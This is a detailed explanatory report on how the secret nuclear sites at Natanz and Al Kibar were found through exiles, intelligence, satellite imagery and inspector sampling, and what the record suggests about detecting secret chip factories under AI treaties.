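# How Clandestine Nuclear Sites Were Discovered, and What the Record Implies for Secret Chip Factories

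## What counts as a clandestine site, and how a discovery is dated

A clandestine nuclear site is a plant or reactor that a state builds in secret, usually because its product could go into weapons. The public record shows in fair detail how outsiders learned of five such sites: the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in Iran, a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria, an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in North Korea, and a suspected one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Exiles, spies, intercepted messages, satellite photographs and purchasing records all helped reveal these sites, and North Korea itself invited American visitors into the Yongbyon plant. Much of the evidence comes from intelligence services and opposition groups with an interest in the story, and they sometimes disagree about who knew what first.

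A weapons programme runs from mining uranium to assembling a bomb. In *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the US National Academies judged that the plants producing the explosive material are generally the easiest part of a programme to detect. These plants make either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the two processes leave very different traces.

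### Centrifuge plants and production reactors

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis comes out slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, plants connect thousands of them in cascades, which pass the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back.

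In an example from the National Academies, a plant enriching uranium to 90 percent might turn 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, into 4 kilograms of product and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium. About half of the uranium-235 would remain in the depleted uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first weapon and calls each amount a "significant quantity". Making ten significant quantities a year of either material takes 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium, so a secret plant also needs a source of uranium (a mine, imports or a diverted stock) and a chemical works to convert it.

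The enrichment plant itself can be modest. For those ten significant quantities, the National Academies estimate some 10,000 centrifuges on about 10,000 square metres of floor, drawing around 300 kilowatts, or 30 watts per machine. Many large commercial buildings draw as much. The plant produces little heat because centrifuges involve no chain reaction and the electricity mostly keeps rotors turning in a near-vacuum, where there is little friction. It could be built underground or pass for a warehouse.

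A production reactor cannot be cool in this way, because the reaction that makes plutonium also makes heat. When uranium-235 atoms in the fuel split, they release neutrons, and uranium-238 absorbs some of these and decays into plutonium. Workers later dissolve the spent fuel in a separate reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. Making ten significant quantities a year requires a reactor with a thermal power of about 250 megawatts. On those figures, the reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day and releases more than 800 times as much heat as the equivalent centrifuge plant. The heat has to go into a river, the sea or the air, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. In 1986, US analysts saw steam rising from the cooling tower of North Korea's first small reactor at Yongbyon, which confirmed that the reactor had started.

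The National Academies therefore call hiding plutonium production "practically impossible". That applies to a reactor in operation. A reactor under construction gives off no more heat than any other building site, so an observer has to rely on its shape, its water supply and what its builders are buying.

### What a state must declare, and when

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to accept safeguards, the declarations and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, reports all its nuclear material and lists its nuclear facilities. According to *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013), the standard text calls for design information for a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced".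 The detailed arrangements that accompanied the agreements set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. Since an enrichment plant takes years to build, a state could build nearly all of one in secret and still meet the deadline.

On 26 February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors closed the gap on paper. It reinterpreted the clause so that a state must report a facility as soon as it decides to build, authorise or modify one, with further details as the design develops. This rule, known as Modified Code 3.1, took effect only as each state accepted the change in its own arrangements. Iran did so on 26 February 2003, days after it had first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. (Iran renounced the rule in 2007, and whether it could do so alone became part of the quarrel over Fordow.)

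"Undeclared", in the strict sense, covers less than "clandestine", because a state may hide a building for years before it breaks a reporting duty, and some of the most revealing buildings carry no such duty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists Iran's failures to report uranium it imported in 1991, the later processing of that uranium, and the places where Iran had stored and used it. It does not list the unannounced construction of the Natanz halls as a failure. The same document notes that a state's basic agreement does not require it to declare a workshop making centrifuge components. Nor must a state declare a plant producing heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

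Iraq had already exposed a deeper weakness. Under its comprehensive agreement, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared through the 1980s, facility by facility, but did not search for material elsewhere in the country. They uncovered a large undeclared effort to enrich uranium only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them wider powers. Much of it relied on electromagnetic separation, an old method that takes far more space and power than centrifuges, so inspectors had missed one of the more conspicuous ways to enrich uranium. According to the National Academies, US intelligence had considerable evidence of an Iraqi build-up before the war, but the programme proved more extensive than previously believed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes Iraq as the most influential of several cases in which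 safeguards designed around declared facilities missed secret ones, although in each the weapons programme came to light or ended before it had produced a weapon.

In February 1992 the Board also confirmed that the IAEA must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, which means looking for what they leave out. The Additional Protocol, a supplement introduced in 1997 that each state can choose to accept, gave the IAEA the tools to do this. A state that accepts it must describe its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples outside declared locations. According to the IAEA, 141 states had a protocol in force by March 2023, but Iran, Syria and North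 Korea did not.

Even with the full set of powers, inspectors need to know where to look. The agency has no spies or reconnaissance satellites of its own, and Baker describes it as relying on voluntary tips from national intelligence services alongside its own limited information.

### Discovery channels

Tips of this kind come through a few channels, each with its own limits. Human sources are people who work on a project, supply it or hear about it. South Africa's bomb programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life and never more than 300 at once, and the National Academies put the minimum for a secret programme at several hundred. A single defector may be enough to expose one. Governments still pay for such information. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) mentions a US reward of $20 million for information on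 Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff. Even when a government pays, it cannot easily be sure that the source is truthful or was in a position to know.

Intercepted communications and procurement leads (evidence from purchases, shipments or suppliers) can connect people, companies and places. A state that cannot make high-strength steel or vacuum pumps has to order them abroad, and the orders may reveal an enrichment programme long before anyone knows where the machines will be installed. Both kinds of evidence are better for establishing that a programme exists than for finding the building.

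Satellites, by contrast, can easily find construction sites and revisit them for years. But to tell what a building is for, analysts need a signature, an outward feature such as a cooling system or power line. US analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first nuclear test in 1964, but they underestimated its capacity and judged it three years from operating. Lanzhou was a gaseous diffusion plant, a type that is enormous and uses a lot of power, so it gave analysts much more to see than a centrifuge hall would.

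Physical samples come closest to proof. Inspectors wipe surfaces with filter paper, and a laboratory can tell from a few particles whether anyone has enriched uranium there, and how far. But the method requires access, or at least a short list of places to test. An IAEA study group estimated in 1999 that a centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of enriched uranium annually. Even at the top of that range, a network of 26 air-sampling stations would cover only a tiny fraction of a million square kilometres of the Middle East. Reprocessing is easier to detect from a distance because it releases krypton-85, a gas that samplers could detect more than 100 kilometres downwind.

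The remaining channel is disclosure by the state itself. Libya opened its programme at the start of 2004 under American and British pressure. A state may also declare a site because it believes others have already found it, in which case the declaration results partly from an earlier discovery through another channel.

### Five dates and two lags

With several channels at work, "when was the site discovered?" is too vague a question to answer. Five dates make it precise:

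1. Construction begins. Analysts usually fix this date afterwards, from archived satellite images.
2. First suspicion: an outside service has reason to think that the state is pursuing such a facility, perhaps with no idea where.
3. Location found: someone outside connects the suspicion to a particular place, or marks a place as suspicious in its own right.
4. Purpose identified with confidence: an outside service concludes that the building is an enrichment plant or a reactor, having weighed the alternatives.
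5. Inspectors or the public learn of it. These two audiences may hear at different times.

The detection lag is the time from the start of construction until the site's purpose is confidently identified. The disclosure lag is the time from that identification until inspectors or the public learn of the site. In a hypothetical case, a state breaks ground in 2000. Customs officials in another country notice odd orders in 2001, a satellite analyst finds the building in 2003, an agent inside confirms its purpose in 2005, and an exile group holds a press conference in 2006. The detection lag is five years and the disclosure lag is one year. The customs officials, the analyst, the agent and the exiles could each be credited with the discovery, but at different dates.

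Real cases are harder to date, mainly because "confidence" can be defined in more than one way. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had known of the site at Fordow for several years and had information from the beginning that Iran intended it as a secret centrifuge plant. They said they waited to disclose it because a half-built facility could have had several uses, and they wanted construction to reach a stage at which its purpose was undeniable. Dating confidence from their private belief gives a shorter detection lag and a longer disclosure lag than dating it from when they could have persuaded a sceptical foreign government. Officials explaining a long silence also have reason to stress both how early they knew and how prudent it was to wait, so such claims need checking against whatever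 imagery and documents exist.

The dates also do not always fall in order. In one case in Iran, inspectors learned of a plant and its stated purpose before they knew its exact location. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli bombing campaign began that day, and they have not seen the plant since. The National's *Nuclear site or 'empty hall'?* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, could not say whether the plant held centrifuges or was "simply an empty hall". Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reported that by November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, although diplomats believed it was in a tunnel complex that the bombing had targeted.

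### The question about chip factories

A fab (semiconductor fabrication plant) is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Baker considers agreements that would limit how states train advanced AI systems. Inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the specialised chips that such training requires, which works only if the inspectors know of all the chips that matter. A secret fab could make chips that lack these mechanisms and appear in no inventory, much as a secret enrichment plant produces uranium that no inspector has counted, so such an agreement would need some way to rule out secret fabs. Whether the channels that exposed nuclear sites would also expose a fab, and how soon, depends on what a fab needs and what it gives off.

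## Who found Natanz, 2000 to 2003

Natanz, about 40 kilometres southeast of the city of Kashan in central Iran, is a complex where Iran began building two centrifuge plants around 2000. It was the first of the five sites to become public, and most accounts credit an Iranian exile group that named it at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. American officials have long insisted that they already knew about it, which may be true even if the exiles were the first to tell the public. How much the officials knew and how they knew it are harder to establish. The evidence ranges from a well-sourced news report to rumour.

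### From construction to declaration

Sources disagree by about a year on when construction began. The exiles said in August 2002 that builders had started two years earlier, which would be 2000, while *Natanz*, Iran Watch's profile of the site, gives 2001. The enrichment programme was much older. Iran eventually told the IAEA that it had decided in 1985 to develop centrifuges and had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Its engineers worked mainly at the Tehran premises of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran until 1997, then at the workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric, also in Tehran. They moved to Natanz in 2002.

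The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group linked to the armed opposition movement Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), held the press conference on 14 August 2002. Alireza Jafarzadeh, the group's American representative, described two secret nuclear projects, one at Natanz and the other near Arak, a city about 240 kilometres south of Tehran (Jafarzadeh, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002).

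A month later Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic organization, told the IAEA's General Conference that Iran planned to build 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades and would need to plan for the fuel cycle. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, asked him whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. According to the IAEA, Aghazadeh gave some information about Iran's intentions and agreed to a visit. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003) dates Iran's official notification to that September, but the IAEA's own record, which is the better authority, dates the first declaration to February 2003.

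ElBaradei was due to travel in October, but the trip slipped to December and Iran then cancelled it. In the same week, on 12 December, CNN reported on the first public satellite images of both sites. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research body, had bought and interpreted the images. ElBaradei reached Natanz on 21 February 2003. During the two-day visit, Iran declared a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. It also confirmed that it was building the heavy water plant at Arak.

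### What the exiles got right and wrong

Jafarzadeh placed the site on the old Kashan–Natanz highway, across from a village called Deh-Zireh, and said the builders were passing it off as an anti-desertification project. He named two construction companies and a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave the front company's street address in Tehran and its director's name. He also described a dispute with the governor's office in Kashan, which atomic officials had not informed about the project, and said that a deputy governor of the province had come to visit and could not get in. Inspectors later confirmed the location and found that Kalaye Electric had indeed worked on the project.

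The group did worse on the site's purpose. In his prepared remarks, Jafarzadeh did not say what Natanz was for or mention enrichment. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news article published the next day, reports that NCRI officials called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), a longer document dated 1 December, similarly gives the site's purpose as producing fuel and supplying reactors.

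That description is more misleading than false. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, so enrichment is one step in making their fuel. But most specialists would take "fuel production" to mean fuel fabrication, in which a factory presses uranium into pellets and loads them into rods. A fabrication plant cannot raise the share of uranium-235, so it offers no route to a bomb by itself. Kerr, in *Exiles and Iran Intel*, calls the group "largely correct" but makes the same qualification. The exiles were more precise about Arak. They identified it as a heavy water project in August, and by December they were describing the chemical process and towers 48 metres high.

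The NCRI's December document also describes two halls at Natanz, each about 2.5 hectares, 8 metres underground and protected by concrete 2.5 metres thick. The Institute later measured each hall at about 3.2 hectares, and Iran Watch's dimensions work out to 2.7 hectares. The document is dated eleven days before the Institute released its images, so if the date is right, the NCRI had another source for its figures.

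Listeners in August still had reason to be cautious. In the same remarks, Jafarzadeh claimed that Iran would be able to conduct a nuclear test within several years and that it led its region in producing biological weapons. Iran did not conduct a test in those years. Outsiders could tell the accurate street address from the sweeping allegations only by checking each claim, because they all came from the same speaker on the same authority.

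### What American intelligence knew, and how well the claims stand up

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, gave the rival account in a blog post, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). He wrote that the United States already knew Iran had a secret centrifuge programme, watched it dig two enormous holes near Natanz, and told the IAEA. According to Lewis, someone then leaked the story to the exiles, who garbled it. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

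The best of them comes from Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel*. On 23 December 2002 he reported that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. They relied partly on reconnaissance images, supported by procurement information. About six months before the article, the IAEA had received a limited part of these findings, including precise coordinates, and had assigned a handful of staff to study both sites in commercial satellite images. By his account, then, American suspicions of Natanz date from around the end of 2001, and the IAEA received the tip around June 2002, about two months before the press conference.

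Hibbs's account is fairly credible. He published within months of the events, gave specific details, and had sources on both sides of the handover, among Western officials and inside the IAEA. Arms Control Wonk adds that ElBaradei confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that December. His confirmation lends some support because he had little reason to make American intelligence look good. However, Hibbs's sources were anonymous, and they spoke four months after a group of exiles had apparently made the story public first. The IAEA mentions only the press reports of August 2002 as the basis for ElBaradei's question to Aghazadeh. This omission proves little, since an agency that depends on governments for tips has good reason not to publicize them.

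"Hardening suspicions" is also a weaker claim than knowledge. When ElBaradei toured the site in February 2003, diplomats travelling with him said he was taken aback by how advanced it was, according to the Southeast Missourian's *UN nuclear agency experts arrive in Iran for inspections*. Another post on the same blog, Arms Control Wonk (2006), recalls a State Department official giving a similar account of the agency's reaction. The post suggests that the Americans may have passed on the location without knowing, or without mentioning, how far Iran had got. This seems plausible, because a satellite could show the holes but not the more than one hundred centrifuge casings that stood under a roof.

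George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, claimed prior knowledge in his own name. Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, told an audience at Georgetown University that it was "flat wrong" to say that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agency. He was in a position to know, but he declined to go into detail, named no site, and placed the opposition's reports in "last year", which would be 2003, although Natanz was revealed in August 2002. He was also defending himself, as Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* describes the speech as a hurried reply to David Kay, the former head of the CIA's weapons hunt in Iraq, who had said that revelations about Iran and Libya had caught the agency by surprise. Tenet's denial agrees with Hibbs's report but adds no details that anyone could check.

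Much the same is true of the current and former officials who told *Newsweek* in 2005 that US policymakers had already received every major MEK revelation in classified form from other sources. But President George W. Bush, as Kerr notes, told reporters that the facilities were discovered "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world". Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, quotes a similar remark by John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence who did not hold that post in 2002. Neither man was offering a careful chronology, and Bush's words, taken literally, describe the group publicizing the facilities rather than finding them.

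Another claim is that US intelligence had a spy among Iran's suppliers. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, among others, through a network of middlemen and workshops. Tenet said in his Georgetown speech that American spies had penetrated this network over several years. Lewis cites *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which says that US intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

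The penetration is fairly well supported, because Tenet described it on the record and tied it to a shipment of centrifuge parts for Libya that the United States and its partners stopped in 2003. The identification of Tinner rests on a journalist's account of secret operations. The link from Tinner to Natanz is only an inference. Hibbs's sources mentioned images and purchases but not an agent. The timing does not support the link either, because Iran told the IAEA that it had acquired about 2,000 foreign components in the phase that ended in 1997, and a source recruited late in the 1990s would have learned of that trade mostly after the fact.

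A source in the network could explain why American analysts were looking for an enrichment plant at all. Lewis points to other signs that they were. The Clinton administration worked hard to cut off foreign help for a plant at Isfahan that would make uranium hexafluoride, and Iran later confirmed that its foreign supplier's contract had ended in 1997. Before August 2002, official reports to Congress also warned that Iran was using its civil programme to acquire fuel-cycle technology suited to weapons. All of this is evidence of an early suspicion about Iran's intentions, but none of it points to the site at Natanz.

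The claim that Israel gave the NCRI its information is the weakest of the set. The Christian Science Monitor describes it as "widely believed" but gives no source. Lewis also thinks someone leaked the material to the group but does not say who. No outside source has confirmed the NCRI's own account that the MEK's network inside Iran gathered the information.

The August 2002 text includes details that people on the ground pick up and no satellite could have supplied, such as the row with the governor's office and Aghazadeh's monthly visits. It doesn't include the word "enrichment", which was the purpose of the site and would presumably have appeared in a finished assessment from a foreign service. But a service might have removed that judgement to protect its sources, or the exiles might have misunderstood it. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's nuclear negotiations from 2003, said in a 2004 speech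 that several things had exposed Natanz and that the MEK had played a part. As an Iranian official, he had no wish to flatter the exiles or foreign services, and his version fits the rest of the evidence better than any account with a single discoverer.

If Hibbs was right, an American intelligence service had found the site by mid-2002 at the latest, and became fairly sure of its purpose between late 2001 and mid-2002. Construction started in 2000 or 2001, so the detection lag was roughly one to two years.

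### How the Institute recognised a centrifuge plant

The Institute used commercial satellite images to publicly identify the site, which the intelligence agencies had already found in secret. It started from the NCRI's directions, searched Digital Globe's archive of satellite images, and found one of the site taken on 16 September 2002.

Albright and Hinderstein (2002) tested the exiles' description in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* and judged it unlikely that Natanz held a fuel fabrication plant. They thought it could be an enrichment plant, most likely a gas centrifuge plant given the nature of the buildings. Hinderstein gave this assessment on CNN, and Lewis credits her as the first person to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge facility. The Institute explained its reasoning briefly, citing confidential sources as well as visual evidence.

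The fuller argument came three months later, after a second image was taken on 7 February 2003 and ElBaradei had visited. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) examined the site part by part.

1. **The buried halls.** Two of the underground structures measured about 190 by 170 metres each, and a smaller one of 7,700 square metres stood beside them, apparently to provide services. The two large halls together gave more than 60,000 square metres of floor, which suits a process that repeats one small machine tens of thousands of times.
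2. **The protection.** The September image showed very thick walls, and press reports citing US officials put them at over two metres. The tunnel for vehicles seemed shaped to keep a bomb from flying straight in. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that Iran had buried the plant so that it could survive an air attack.
3. **The surface buildings.** Inside a separate fence stood six large white-roofed buildings with no skylights, exhausts or openings in the roof. Each had its own entrance, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system. Albright and Hinderstein took this for the area where workers would test and assemble centrifuges from parts made elsewhere, with the pilot plant alongside.

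Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant, because a state has little reason to bury six hectares of floor under thick concrete for that purpose. A gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Lanzhou would have needed far more power. Arak was easier to identify because its process is visible from outside. A heavy water plant needs tall exchange towers and a great deal of water, and the Arak site had a river beside it. The Institute could identify it by photo interpretation, comparing it with known heavy water plants. It also looked for a reactor that would use the heavy water and correctly found none, since Iran told the IAEA in May 2003 that it had not started building one.

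From the floor area Albright and Hinderstein estimated what the finished plant could do. They allowed about one square metre per centrifuge, giving some 50,000 machines. They then assumed that each machine would deliver up to 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort:

50,000 centrifuges × 5 SWU = 250,000 SWU a year

Iran's planned 6,000 megawatts of reactors would need about 600,000 SWU a year, and the plant could supply at most two-fifths of that. Highly enriched uranium for three weapons a year would take about 10,000 SWU, or 4 percent of the plant's capacity. The size of the halls therefore fitted Iran's civilian explanation, but it would also have given the plant more than enough capacity for a weapons programme.

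The estimate of 5 SWU was too high. According to Iran Watch, the design that Iran's machines followed could reportedly produce about 3 SWU a year, and the machines produced less than a third of that. At 1 SWU each, 50,000 centrifuges would produce 50,000 SWU a year, far too little for Iran's reactors but still enough for weapons. The figure of 50,000 machines matched what Iran had told ElBaradei in February, but the Institute wrote after that visit and drew on what officials had seen, so the match doesn't show that it predicted the number. The Institute's December prediction came before the visit and was correct.

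In September 2002 the underground structures were still partly open, and an analyst could see walls, the interior layout and a road leading down. By February 2003 the smaller building had most of its roof, and the road had largely disappeared below ground. An analyst who first looked at Natanz a few years later would have had much less evidence.

### Kalaye Electric and the particles

Images could not show how Iran had learned to build centrifuges, or whether it had already enriched uranium. In February 2003, Iran initially said that the programme had begun in 1997, relied on published information and computer simulation, and had never put nuclear material into a centrifuge. Over the next eight months, inspectors disproved most of this account, largely by testing samples wiped from surfaces.

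Inspectors began at the Natanz pilot plant, where they took baseline samples between March and June 2003. Such samples are taken before a new plant receives any uranium, so that inspectors can interpret later findings. The samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, though Iran said the building had never held nuclear material. In August Iran blamed contamination from imported centrifuge components, abandoning its claim that the programme was home-grown. Centrifuge experts working for the IAEA had meanwhile recognised the machines as an early European design. They also judged that nobody could have developed the technology to the level seen at Natanz without testing centrifuges on uranium hexafluoride.

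That testing must have happened somewhere, and attention turned to Kalaye Electric, the company Jafarzadeh had called Kala-Electric. Its workshop was a small complex that had passed for a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran admitted in February that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but refused a visit. In March it let inspectors see part of the premises but kept one building shut, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. It opened the whole workshop in May but allowed no sampling until August. By then Iran had altered the premises considerably, and the inspectors warned that this might spoil the results.

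The samples nevertheless contained particles of both high and low enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory, and the agency put this to Iran on 16 September 2003. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium hexafluoride imported in 1991. It said that the tests, carried out between 1999 and 2002, had used 1.9 kilograms of the gas and reached an enrichment of 1.2 percent. Iranian officials had earlier told inspectors that this gas had escaped through leaking valves. At the start of October they had also told inspectors that the workshop's old centrifuges were scrap. The machines were in fact stored elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran presented them at Natanz at the end of the month.

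Uranium enriched to 1.2 percent cannot account for highly enriched particles, so the IAEA was still investigating Iran's claim of contamination in November 2003. It had no doubt that Iran should have declared the workshop, because the equipment there could separate isotopes at pilot scale. Failing to declare it was a clear breach, unlike the digging at Natanz. The workshop was modest and located in the capital, so no one was likely to pick it out from a satellite image.

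### How much credit the exiles deserve

The NCRI was probably not the first outsider to know about Natanz, so the case for crediting it rests on what followed its press conference. By Hibbs's account, the IAEA had held the coordinates since about June 2002, but its first recorded question to Iran about the site came in September, when ElBaradei could cite newspaper reports. Inspectors who already know where to look from a secret tip can use a public allegation to question a government without exposing their source. The publicity also makes it awkward for the government to say nothing. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile of the site, attributes Aghazadeh's statement about the fuel cycle directly to the revelations. The New York Review of Books traces the international pressure on Iran, at least in part, to the same moment.

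The NCRI's details were also useful to others. The Institute found its image by following the group's directions. When the IAEA raised the Kalaye workshop in February 2003, it cited unnamed open sources, but the NCRI had published the company's name six months earlier. That name led to the strongest physical evidence in the case.

The exiles deserve only part of the credit, because some of this might have happened anyway. The United States had already gone to the IAEA, and in October 2002, according to the headline of Hibbs's article, it briefed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. The publicity from the press conference may have hastened that briefing. Iran also faced a legal deadline. It first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003, so the old rule of 180 days' notice would have required it to give the agency design information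 by late December 2002. It supplied the information in May 2003. Given its record on the imported uranium and the workshop, no one can assume that Iran would have met the deadline unprompted. At best, the rule would have brought the pilot plant into the open a few months later than the exiles did.

Publicity also gave Iran a warning. Six months passed between the press conference and ElBaradei's visit, and Iran dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye Electric at the end of 2002, after the NCRI had named the company and before any inspector had been inside. The press conference may not have been the cause, since Iran was moving the work to Natanz anyway. But it gave the workshop's owners a year to clean it before inspectors took samples there.

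## How Al Kibar was identified as a reactor, 1997 to 2008

In 2001, Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in the country's eastern desert about 800 metres from the Euphrates. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly complete. No exile group had named the site and no inspector had asked about it, so the public first heard of it through leaks after the bombing.

The fullest account of how intelligence services recognised the reactor is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session for reporters on 24 April. The anonymous officials spoke with hindsight, and they hoped their account would put pressure on North Korea in talks about its nuclear programme. But for most steps in the identification, they admitted how much they had not known, and inspectors have since confirmed their main conclusion.

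### From contacts to a region

In 2001 US intelligence acquired information about dealings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials. Analysts then went back to older reports that they had not understood when they collected them, and estimated that the cooperation had begun around 1997, several years before the US suspected it. One US official stressed that this was an estimate and "not court-of-law evidence".

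By 2003 the analysts judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, because senior staff from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex were taking part. North Korea had long sold missiles to Syria, so a delegation's visit could have been about missiles, but the Yongbyon staff had no obvious role in a missile sale. The analysts still did not know what the two countries were working on, or where.

The officials also said that in 2002 North Koreans had been buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and had sought a component for a gas-cooled reactor. They did not say when they had learned of these purchases or connected them with Syria. An analyst who understood the component order in 2002 would have had a good idea of the reactor's type, yet the judgement in 2003 was only that the work was "probably" nuclear. Analysts therefore seem more likely to have made the connection later.

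The US government published little at the time that supports the officials' chronology. Crail notes in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never mentioned North Korea as a possible source of nuclear technology for Syria. The 2004 report instead raised the possibility of help from A. Q. Khan's network. The omission does not disprove the 2003 judgement, because the CIA may have kept its suspicion of North Korea out of public documents.

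According to the officials, the Americans received indications in 2005 of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria but did not yet know its exact location. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) repeats a *Der Spiegel* report that the US National Security Agency noticed heavy telephone traffic between Pyongyang and Al Kibar in the spring of 2004 and passed its file to Israel. If so, the Americans had the name of the place a year before the officials said they knew even the region. The officials were closer to the events than the magazine was, but they refused to discuss sources, so they would probably have omitted any intercepted calls.

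### A large building with nothing to identify it

Analysts now had a region to search. They went through satellite images and, in 2005 or 2006, found a large unidentified building near the river. The only good images they had showed the building already complete on the outside. They looked for a massive electrical supply, heavy ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system, but saw none of them.

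Syria hid the building in a canyon, with an earth mound to block the view from the canyon floor. Once the main reactor hall was finished, builders added thin curtain walls and a light false roof to disguise an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor as a plain box. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a considerable part of the structure was below ground, as was the high-voltage power equipment. Syria also placed no air defences nearby. Oleson, drawing on a book by the journalist Yaakov Katz, describes a building made to look like an old Ottoman fort, with rubble and stray animals around it.

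Some of the missing signatures would have been missing even if Syria had hidden nothing. A reactor built only to make plutonium doesn't supply electricity, so it needs no power lines to carry electricity away. Steam from a cooling tower had revealed the reactor at Yongbyon in 1986. Al Kibar needed no tower because it was designed to send its heat into the Euphrates, and it had never run, so it had no heat to release. Builders finished the outside of the pump house and the river pipeline only in early August 2007, a month before the bombing.

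Timing made the reactor even harder to identify. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) uses satellite images to date the start of construction to between 26 April and 4 August 2001. Satellites had therefore photographed the site in its early years, but nobody had a reason to study that stretch of river. American analysts got their first good look at Al Kibar after the false roof was on, whereas at Natanz the Institute for Science and International Security had the luck to find an image taken while the underground halls were still partly open.

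### The photographs from Vienna

What settled the matter was a set of ground-level photographs, which Israel had reportedly stolen from a Syrian official.

Accounts of when Israel became suspicious differ by more than two years. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* dates the Israeli military's intelligence effort from 2004, citing coverage of Israel's official admission in 2018 that it had carried out the strike. Oleson writes that analysts at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported a Syrian nuclear programme in February 2004, but that their director, Meir Dagan, was sceptical. Oleson adds that military intelligence took its own suspicions to the Mossad in mid-2006 and asked for help confirming them. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, writes that Israel picked up signs of renewed nuclear activity only towards the end of 2006. The accounts may differ partly because they count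 different things as suspicion. Libya's secret programme had surprised Israel in December 2003, and Israel's general worry about its neighbours could easily have come well before any evidence about this building.

The Mossad targeted Ibrahim Othman, head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Makovsky, Othman was in Vienna in the first days of March 2007 for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. While he was out, agents entered his home there, took files from his computer and left in less than an hour. Oleson adds that they installed software to keep monitoring the computer, and notes that *Der Spiegel* reported that the operation took place in London.

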